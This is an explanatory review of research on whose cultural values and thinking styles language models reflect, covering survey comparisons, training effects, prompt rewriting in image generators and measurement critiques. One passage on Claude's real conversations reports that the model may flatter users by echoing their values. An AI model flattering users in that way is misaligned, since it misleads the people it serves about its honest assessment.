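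Ryan and colleagues also found that a biased reward model doesn't necessarily pass on its bias. They used the reward model behind Starling, an open chat model, to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. On average, it rated the United States above 99.4% of other countries, and its ratings of foreign countries closely matched Americans' views in Gallup polls. But Starling itself didn't adopt this ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of the model it was built on. Ryan and colleagues think this is because preference training rarely included such questions.

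Post-training often improved the models' abilities in languages other than English. The developers of Tülu 2, another open chat model, meant to train it in English, but 13.1% of its example answers were in other languages. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested. The models did worse in languages that made up little of their data. On a test of finding answers in a passage, Zephyr, whose example answers were 99.9% English, became significantly worse in six of the nine languages. All four chat models got worse on the same test in Bengali, which accounted for 71 of Tülu's more than one million examples.

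In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 open questions in 24 languages, such as what values shape family life, and told them to pick a place as an example. The models usually chose a country where people speak the language of the question. When they chose another country, five of them named Japan most often, two named the United States, and one named both equally often. The range of examples was narrow, though not simply Western.

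To find out where the habit begins, the team gave the English questions to twelve post-trained models and their base models. Ten of the twelve named more countries after post-training, but eleven spread their answers less evenly, with more of them going to a few countries, mainly the United States and Japan. For the OLMo models, whose developers release versions from the intermediate stages, most of this concentration appeared during training on example answers. Later preference training partly reversed it in one model, OLMo-2-32B. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, that model scored 0.77 before post-training, 0.65 after the example answers and 0.71 at the end.

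The comparison is imperfect because base models continue text while post-trained models answer questions, so the two may treat the same prompt as different tasks. The base models' more even spread may also come partly from less focused answers rather than a broader outlook.

Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers also matter most for models' opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, using GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written set, raised the same model's share of supportive answers by 15 points. The creators of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to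 follow instructions, so any effect on answers about immigration was incidental. The model trained on WildChat probably learned to avoid taking positions from GPT-3.5's answers.

Preference training changed the models' opinions less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the standard datasets. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so training on them does little to change a model's position. Some of the changes were still large. One training method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way. Raters can therefore change a model's values considerably if developers ask them to choose between answers that express different values.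 The way the reward model combines raters' choices also matters most to a minority in this case.

A newer study, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), points to pretraining instead. It tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. Each test paired a stereotype with its opposite (Italy is full of lazy people, or of diligent people) and measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability. A small OLMo 2 model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining, as it was learning the language. Post-training changed the overall bias score very little. The stereotypes that the models favoured also tended to contain words that often appear together in their training text.

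Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining, but their experiments show that this is hard. They compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit text made the gender results more balanced, but the race results improved on one test and got worse on the other.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Yahia and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to sentences written by someone else, while Bhatia and colleagues and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues examined what models write. The model OLMo 2 7B appears in both the stereotype study and the study of countries. Its stereotypes formed early and stayed, but its heavy reliance on a few countries appeared after it was trained on example answers. Post-training can evidently change what a model writes while leaving many of its underlying associations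 in place.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested AceGPT-7B, a model meant for one culture, which its developers had post-trained on Arabic text. The model's survey answers did not place it clearly on a map of countries' values. The survey had only ten questions, all in English, so the test may have caused this result.

### Prompts that users never see

A product can add stereotypes even after training ends. Many commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite each request before drawing anything, and users typically can't turn this off. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studies this step in two OpenAI systems and one from Google. Its test set, WORLDVIEW, contains 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", plus versions of each for 31 combinations of language and place,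 for a total of 8,960 prompts.

The researchers compared each rewritten prompt with the system's rewrite of the same request with no country named. Prompts about the United States differed least from this default in all three systems, followed by those about Britain. For other places, the systems often added the same few words whatever the subject, such as chalets and fondue for Switzerland, deserts and palms for Saudi Arabia, and pyramids and the sphinx for Egypt. The repetition was worst for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, even though they are rich and Western.

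To test whether rewriting caused the stereotypes, Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos were typical of the Australian pictures and pubs of the British ones only when the prompts had been rewritten. The image models' own biases cannot explain this difference, because each model received both versions. India was a partial exception, because the models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings and one company's rewriting model, though a smaller test on Switzerland gave similar results. A developer could remove some of these stereotypes by changing the rewriting step, without retraining the image model.

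## Whose values do models express when surveyed?

To learn which values a model expresses, researchers give it opinion surveys that pollsters give people and see whose answers are closest to the model's. Its training text, raters and written principles influence the model but don't show which values it ends up expressing. Most claims that AI has "Western values" are based on these survey comparisons. They mainly compare countries, though recent ones also cover income, education and religion.

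### How researchers survey a model

Researchers begin with a survey that people in many places have already answered, usually the World Values Survey. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey instead, partly because models may have memorized the better-known survey's questions and results. They asked ten models 47 of the European survey's questions on values and opinions, such as whether most people can be trusted and whether the government should reduce differences in income. They asked each model every question 20 times, because a model's answer can change from one run to the next, and kept its most common answer. They then compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

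Their agreement score for one person and one model is

agreement = average over all questions of (1 − |*a*ₚ − *a*ₘ| ÷ *R*)

Here *a*ₚ is the person's answer, *a*ₘ is the model's, and *R* is the number of answer options. If the person answers 2 and the model answers 1 on a question with five options, they score 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. If the person then picks 3 and the model picks 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, they score 1 − 4/11, or about 0.64. Their agreement over the two questions is the average, 0.72. A model's agreement with a group is the average of its scores with the group's members.

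The formula favours models that give neutral answers. A model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale is at most two points from any person's answer, so it can't score below 0.6, whereas a model that picks an end of the scale can score as low as 0.2. A high score may therefore mean that a model's values are close to people's or only that it gives neutral answers.

Researchers can ask a model how important God is, which shows the values it expresses by default. They can also ask how important God is to the average Nigerian, which tests how accurately it can describe Nigerians' views. A model could give very secular answers to the first question and still answer the second accurately.

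### The first comparisons

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer instead of collecting repeated answers. They then calculated how much of that probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match a given group's answers. On this measure, if everybody in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all".

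On most topics, the models' answers matched the American public's about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other. Models trained only to predict text came closest to the views of political moderates, while those trained further on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. However, text-davinci-003, which was trained on feedback, matched every political group worse than davinci, an OpenAI model without that training. It tended to put nearly all its probability on a single answer. For example, its answers implied an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden. None of the nine models closely matched the views of people who were widowed, Mormon or over 65.

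Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Its answers were also more concentrated on a single option than those of any population surveyed. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians had chosen it in the surveys.

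The most quoted result comes from Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?*, which appeared in 2023. They put the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Its nearest neighbours were the United States and Uruguay, and the most distant nations included Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For each nation, they also calculated how closely GPT's answers followed the national averages from question to question. This similarity fell as a nation's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score. (They also gave GPT tests of thinking style, which are a separate matter from values.)

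The paper also reports that when the team reduced the survey to its main statistical dimensions, GPT was an outlier among all the nations on two of the first four. So although GPT resembled Western countries more than others, it differed from every country in some respects.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map condenses ten survey items, including happiness, trust, national pride and attitudes to abortion, into two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models were closest to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and furthest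 from the map's combined group of African and Muslim countries.

As evidence for a Western tilt first accumulated, some studies also found that models expressed conservative values. *AI Psychometrics* reports that several models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. Americans who stress those values are usually conservative. Santurkar and colleagues likewise found that generally liberal models expressed conservative views on religion. The models' leanings therefore depended on the topic and the questionnaire.

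### What newer models answer

Wightman and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The models' average agreement with the whole sample ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but all of them tended to agree more with the same groups. The table gives the average gaps across the ten models, and its last column converts each gap into steps on a five-option question.

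| Comparison | Gap in agreement | Steps on a five-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria (highest and lowest countries) | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

The gaps are consistent but modest. On a typical five-option question, the models' answers were less than half a step closer to Swedes' answers than to Bulgarians'. Agreement with the models also rose with education, with a noticeable jump at the doctoral level, and was higher among people in white-collar jobs and people interested in politics. It was lower among religious people and those who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority.

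A few results don't fit the idea that models express the views of an online urban elite. People living on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models more than city dwellers did. People who spent the least time online also agreed with the models more than average, as did those who spent the most, although the first group presumably wrote little of the training text. Wightman and colleagues could not explain this.

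Sweden has more graduates and fewer religious people than many countries, which might account for its high score. To check, the researchers reweighted each country's sample so that all the countries had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on. The differences between countries hardly changed. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, at least as much as all 15 personal characteristics together. Country and personal characteristics combined explained at most 43% for any model, so more than half of the variation was between people who fell into the same survey categories.

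The importance of country also depends on what counts as a value. Country explained much less for most of the models on the survey's 21 questions about abstract personal values, in which respondents say how similar they are to an imaginary person. It mattered more on topics such as climate change, trust in institutions and gay rights, where national politics and media may influence opinion. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and homosexuality may also account for some of the gaps by religion and sex, since the models either supported equal rights or declined to answer.

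Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, also found large differences by topic when they questioned one model in several languages. Its answers on personal and bioethical matters clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. It was strict about anti-civic behaviour in every language, while its answers about political violence were more spread out. A single score for how "Western" a model is would average over these differences.

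### Rich or Western?

Several results suggest that wealth predicts agreement with models better than being Western does, as it did in the regression by Qi and colleagues. They also found that when GPT-3.5 Instruct answered as people from named countries, it represented East Asian populations relatively well, about as well as the cluster of mostly Western countries. *Which Humans?* reports a correlation of .85 between GPT's similarity to a nation and the nation's income per person (on a logarithmic scale). The correlation with cultural distance from the United States was weaker, at −.70, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same nations. The European results extend the pattern to individuals, because people who found it hard to live on their income agreed less with the models than people who lived comfortably.

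None of this shows that the models favour rich people as such, because richer societies also tend to be more secular and better educated, and to have more people online. Qi and colleagues separated some of these factors statistically, but they had only 64 countries and territories, whose scores on the five WEIRD dimensions were closely related, and they tested one old model. The European study can't settle the question, because its poorer countries are mostly in the Balkans and the east, where history and religion differ as well as income. The evidence does rule out a simple division between the West and everybody else. A survey comparing only Americans with Japanese people would miss most of the populations whose answers differ from the models'.

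### Models' estimates of other people's values

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They repeated each query ten times and compared the 103,680 responses with a survey of 90,802 people, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

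Compared with the survey results, the models overestimated how concerned the average American, Canadian and Australian were with morality, and underestimated how concerned the average Nigerian, Moroccan and Indonesian were. They tended to overestimate concern with care and underestimate concern with purity. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. They also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

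Misjudging what other people value is a different failing from having Western values. A model whose own answers were perfectly neutral could still tell a charity that Moroccans care less about fairness than they do. This failing is also directly relevant to some social scientists' proposal to use models in place of survey participants.

The study has two weaknesses. The main survey took place online, so participants in poorer countries were probably more educated and connected than other people there. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If Nigerians choose "strongly agree" more readily than Canadians with the same convictions, a model whose answers don't reflect this habit will seem to underestimate the strength of Nigerians' moral convictions. A second questionnaire, covering 63 countries, produced the same pattern, but a habit that affects all questionnaires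 would have affected that one too.

Durmus and colleagues give an example of a model that misrepresented public opinion both in its default answer and in its estimate of Russian views. About 31% of Americans, and about the same share of Russians, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 74% when asked how someone from Russia would respond, exaggerating a difference between the two countries that hardly existed.

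Models can also understate differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that when models represented different countries on six cultural dimensions, the results for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. This suggests that a model's estimate can look accurate for a country simply because that country is close to average. Sukiennik and colleagues adjusted their measure of alignment to allow for this.

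### Do these surveys measure anything?

A person who believes that most people can be trusted will normally say so whether "yes" is the first option or the last, but a model's answer may depend on how the options are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between national averages in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' judgements.

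Leaving out a neutral answer option can make a model appear prejudiced. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, after making it choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when they offered four options with no neutral one, but it chose "no preference" every time when they added that option.

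Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking was largely an artifact of the test. But a model that has learned to avoid offence would also choose a neutral option when one is available, and might still lean one way when forced to choose. The experiment shows that the earlier result was fragile, but not that GPT-4o has no leanings.

They also tested whether a model that resembles a country on one kind of value will resemble it on others. They grouped countries by one or two of six cultural dimensions and compared the groups with those based on all six. The groups matched little better than chance in both the human data and the models' answers, so part of the problem is generalizing about any culture from a few questions.

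In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured how much this instability matters for the cultural map. They put its ten items to twelve models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answer varies when researchers repeat the same prompt, the second how much it varies across 30 wordings of the instructions, and the third how much the average answer differs between models. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

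Of the 117 cases for which Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Newer or larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on two.

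Yet all ten models that could be placed on the map landed in its self-expression half under neutral instructions, including four from Chinese developers. These two findings are compatible because the ratio compares models with one another, not with countries. If every model gave nearly the same answers, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio could be huge, even if all of them were clearly far from Ethiopia. When the ratio for a question is high, nobody should claim that one model is more Western than another on that question. A high ratio is much weaker evidence about whether the models as a group lean in one direction.

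Noise alone would also scatter the models. If each were equally likely to land in either half, all ten would land in a half chosen beforehand about once in a thousand attempts. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but developers train them on overlapping text. The models also answered the same ten questions in English, and Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the shared position may come more from this test than from the training text.

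The English wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not most closely match those of people who speak these languages. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that his team's results were largely unchanged when it repeated its survey with newer models and in Spanish. Vicario and colleagues also found the closest match with WEIRD countries across several languages.

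The instructions in the map studies raise another problem. Researchers tell the model that it is a human being, and in some versions an average one, so its position on the map may partly reflect its estimate of what people are generally like. If so, the error is in that estimate, since the average person in the world doesn't share the values of Protestant Europe. Wightman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their questions without such an introduction, and still found better agreement with richer and more secular Europeans.

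Their method has its own weaknesses. They used only one wording for each question. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on only 15% of the questions, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models with the highest agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to answer at the middle of the scale, which raises the score under their formula. The researchers checked whether the gaps between groups came from people's tendency to give extreme or moderate answers. They concluded that this tendency did not explain the main pattern, though it might contribute for these two models.

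Refusals distort the results in a more systematic way. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the map's questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model. These questions are among those that separate countries most clearly. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them on controversial subjects. As developers train models to avoid such disputes, surveys will increasingly measure only the views that models still express.

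Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results noisier. AceGPT-7B sometimes refused to answer how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked some models about "the role of God" instead. The new wording made this the noisiest item in the test. When they restored the original wording, the item's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

Even perfectly consistent answers might not measure a model's values. Psychologists distinguish reliability (getting the same result each time) from validity (measuring the right thing). A bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but not valid. When a Kenyan says she is proud of her nationality, she is describing a feeling about her own country, but a model has no nationality, so it isn't obvious what its answer to the same question describes. Surveys are imperfect measures of people's values too. Wightman and colleagues cite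 research from 2016 which found that value scales from the World Values Survey are hard to compare between countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies.

The critique is strongest against precise claims, such as that a certain model's values are closest to those of the Netherlands or that it has become more secular than its predecessor. The broad tilt towards rich, secular and Western populations is much less likely to be an accident of wording. It has appeared with different surveys, models, languages and scoring methods, and Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the prompt template and the order of the options. But a tilt in survey answers may or may not carry over to the advice people receive.

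### Values in real conversations

Users rarely ask an assistant survey questions, such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues therefore looked for values in what Anthropic's Claude wrote to its users. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and label the values in them. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels and judged 98.8% of them accurate.

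This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", each in 23% of the conversations, and "transparency", in 17%. Surveys designed for people rarely cover such values. The rarer values included "filial piety", which the model might well have appeared to lack in a survey.

The values Claude expressed depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in advice on relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The values also depended on the user. When Claude supported values that a user had expressed, it repeated one of them in about 20% of cases. It strongly resisted users' values in only 3% of conversations, typically when users wanted harmful or unethical content. An assistant that adapts this much could express different values to users in Lagos and London even if it gave the same survey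 answers in both cities.

Huang and colleagues argue that fixed questionnaires miss this variation, but their own method has limits. Anthropic was studying its own product and used Claude to judge Claude's answers. The researchers acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in what it reads. They also reduced each value to a short English label, which may hide differences between cultures. "Respect" may mean something different between a father and son in Seoul than between colleagues in Chicago. Finally, they acknowledge that Claude may be flattering users when it repeats their values.

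They sorted the conversations by task and by the values users stated, but did not compare users' countries. The results therefore can't show whether Claude would bring up healthy boundaries with parents as often to the nurse in Nairobi as to a nurse in Toronto, or whether it would recognize the Nairobi nurse's duty to her parents as a value before she mentioned it.

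## Do models think like people in general, or like some people?

Two people who hold the same values can still reason differently. Two managers may both want to be fair to an employee who keeps arriving late, but one assumes that he is disorganized, while the other wonders whether his bus route has changed. Psychologists call the first explanation dispositional, because it points to the person's character, and the second situational. Researchers can therefore learn little about how a model reasons from its answers to survey questions about values, so they have borrowed other tests from psychology.

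### Shampoo, hair and beard

In the triad task, a common test of thinking style, participants see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two are most closely related. Pairing hair with beard counts as analytic because they belong to the same category, while pairing shampoo with hair counts as holistic because they go together in use. Both answers are reasonable. In earlier research, people in WEIRD populations chose the analytic pair more often than other people did.

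Atari and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT 20 sets of three items and asked which two in each set were most closely related. They ran the test 1,100 times and compared GPT's answers with those of 31 human populations. GPT's average was closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. They summed up the likely cause as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", meaning that a model trained mostly on text from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies will answer like people from those societies, though they did not examine the training text.

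Nearly all the human participants were visitors to a psychology website. The rest were Mapuche, an Indigenous people of South America, whom researchers interviewed in person with a similar test. Like other online samples, the website sample probably over-represents educated people in poorer countries, so the true differences between populations may be larger than the study suggests. The 1,100 repetitions give a precise measure of how one model answers these 20 triads, but they don't show how it would answer different ones.

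A model can also match a group's average without answering the way its members do. For example, if Dutch people chose the holistic pair 40% of the time on each of 20 triads, and a model always chose it on eight of them and never on the other twelve, both would average 40%.

In another test, Atari and colleagues asked GPT, again 1,100 times, to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". People in WEIRD populations tend to complete it with personal attributes, such as being hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT's answers resembled the WEIRD pattern. This result concerns GPT's beliefs about people, not how it describes itself. If "average person" means the average human being, GPT made a factual error, because most people do not live in WEIRD societies. But GPT may have interpreted a question in English as being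 about English speakers.

### The same model in two languages

All of this describes one model's default, and a default can change with the prompt. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave the same psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model took each test 100 times in each language. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes three tests of thinking style:

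- The models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated possible causes. In Chinese, they gave more weight to the situation, and in English, more to the person's character.
- They judged arguments such as "All things made of plants are healthy; cigarettes are made of plants; therefore cigarettes are healthy." In English, they more often accepted that the conclusion followed. In Chinese, they more often rejected it because it was implausible.
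- They estimated the chance of surprising changes, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults. Their estimates were higher in Chinese.

Other tests concerned how closely people are tied to one another, which has more to do with values than reasoning. When the researchers asked for advertising slogans for products such as insurance, the models recommended slogans about family protection more often in Chinese and slogans about personal peace of mind more often in English. One English sentence telling the model that it was an average person born and living in China made its English answers resemble the Chinese ones.

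If these results hold generally, the language of the prompt changes which patterns of reasoning a model is likely to use, so the model does not have one fixed WEIRD style. In the same way, mentioning Jaipur changes the likely colour of a wedding dress.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that Lu and colleagues' results hold generally. They tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, with 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 per task in the earlier study. They found almost no overall effect of language. The models from Google, Anthropic and xAI showed no significant difference between languages in any of the four main experiments. On the question of what causes behaviour, three of the eight models answered differently depending on the language, but one of them shifted in the opposite direction from the other two.

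The wording of the question affected the models' answers far more than the language it was asked in. In one experiment, the models estimated how likely two people in conflict were to get on better in future. Adding a sentence saying that people often grow and change raised the estimates by 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching languages changed them by about 0.005.

However, some of Sun and Wang's instructions may have removed the effect they were looking for. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang had to write their own. In the experiment on causes of behaviour, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both English and Chinese. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so they too would have predicted little difference between the two languages. Sun and Wang also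 told models, in their sample instructions, to assume nothing about cultural background and to choose a neutral rating when a story lacked detail.

Their result on logical arguments is harder to dismiss. None of the eight models judged them significantly differently in the two languages. This may be because newer models are better at logic. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on the language, so any cultural difference in a model's judgments should disappear as it improves at this task.

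Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave the triad task to GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, running it 100 times for each model in each language. They subtracted the number of category pairings from relational ones, so a higher score is more holistic. The average was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, and they reported no significant effect of language.

That average hides two large and opposite effects. Hu and colleagues report separate scores for ERNIE of 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Both models ran the same number of times, so GPT-4o must have scored 2 × 7.10 − 5.30 = 8.90 in Chinese and 2 × 7.04 − 6.78 = 7.30 in English.

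| Model | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (American) | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Chinese) | 5.30 | 6.78 |

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o became more holistic in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would have predicted, while ERNIE became less so. GPT-4o, the American model, was also more holistic than ERNIE, the Chinese one, in both languages, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply shared their developers' thinking style. Both models preferred relational pairs overall, which is hard to reconcile with Atari and colleagues' finding that GPT resembled Dutch people. However, the two studies used different triads and model versions, and Hu and colleagues did not give their triads to people.

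The same two models behaved differently on other tests. When asked why an employee was often late, ERNIE gave more weight to collective causes than GPT-4o did, but also slightly more to individual ones. People who give more weight to one kind of cause usually give less to the other. Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture", which they attribute to mixing text from many cultures and then training the result to be a cheerful assistant. They did not test that explanation by comparing models before and after post-training. Part of the inconsistency they report also has a simpler explanation, because they contrast how the American and Chinese systems draw landscapes with how they describe scenes, and separate image models made the drawings.

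These experiments are poor support for the claim that language models in general reason like Westerners, because the results change with the model, the language and the test, sometimes in opposite directions. But individual answers can still have a cultural slant. A shopkeeper who asks GPT-4 for a slogan gets one that emphasizes either the family or the individual, and will probably never learn that asking in another language would have produced the other.

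### Models in place of human participants

Whom a model resembles matters in practice when researchers use models instead of people. The economist John Horton has argued that language models are "implicit computational models of humans", and that an economist could therefore give one information and preferences and watch what it does. If the model resembles only some humans, the results will apply only to them.

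The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The collection contains more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants, mostly in experiments on learning and decision-making. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's earlier choices. In almost every case, it predicted the choices of participants held out of its training data better than the specialized models psychologists had built for particular experiments.

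Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is heavily biased towards WEIRD participants. Their main test cannot detect the effects of this bias, because the held-out participants came from the same experiments as the training participants. A model trained on American students playing the Ultimatum Game would predict other American students well, but might fail completely with the Tsimane, who made low offers and accepted them. Centaur's accuracy shows that it has learned regularities in the behaviour of the people psychologists usually study. Showing that these regularities hold for people in general would require data from other populations.

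Some critics doubt that Centaur models thinking at all. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people typically manage about seven. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), removed or changed the instructions for some tasks and found that Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. A person following the new instructions would have chosen differently, which suggests that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the sequence of answers. Predicting people's choices is useful, for instance to check whether a planned experiment is likely to work, but it is weaker evidence about how people choose.

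Centaur predicts the behaviour of participants in general. Other researchers ask ordinary chat models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a Black woman or a person with a disability. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025) by comparing four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined members of another group would.

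For some groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations more than what members of the group wrote. Wang and colleagues point out that training text rarely includes its author's identity. Sighted people often write the web pages that mention blindness, while a blind person reviewing a restaurant may never mention being blind. A model trained on both will associate the word "blind" mainly with sighted people's writing about blind people. Adding more text by blind people would not entirely solve this, because much of it would not be labeled as theirs.

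The models' answers also varied less than those of real members of each group. Wang and colleagues call this flattening and attribute it to training that rewards likely text. But preference training and choosing the most probable words probably remove more variety than pretraining does.

Wang and colleagues found partial remedies. Giving the model a name common in a group, instead of naming the group, made its answers less like an outsider's imitation, and adding randomness made them more varied. They accept that models can sometimes be useful, for example to supplement human responses or where a study might harm participants, but advise caution whenever a participant's identity matters to the question.

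### How much do people's minds differ?

Everything so far has assumed that populations think differently. Some of the most striking evidence for this came from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length seem unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. In the 1960s, the psychologist Marshall Segall and his colleagues reported that American students in Illinois saw a strong illusion, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa barely saw it, if at all. They thought people learned to see the illusion by growing up among buildings with square corners. This is the disputed example in Henrich and colleagues' 2010 review.

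In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. The illusion works with dots instead of lines, and many animals are susceptible to it. It also works by touch. In one experiment, blindfolded people who felt raised lines on paper experienced it about as strongly as people who looked at the figure. Most tellingly, nine children in northern India who had been blind from birth, and had never seen a square corner clearly, saw the illusion soon after surgeons restored their sight.

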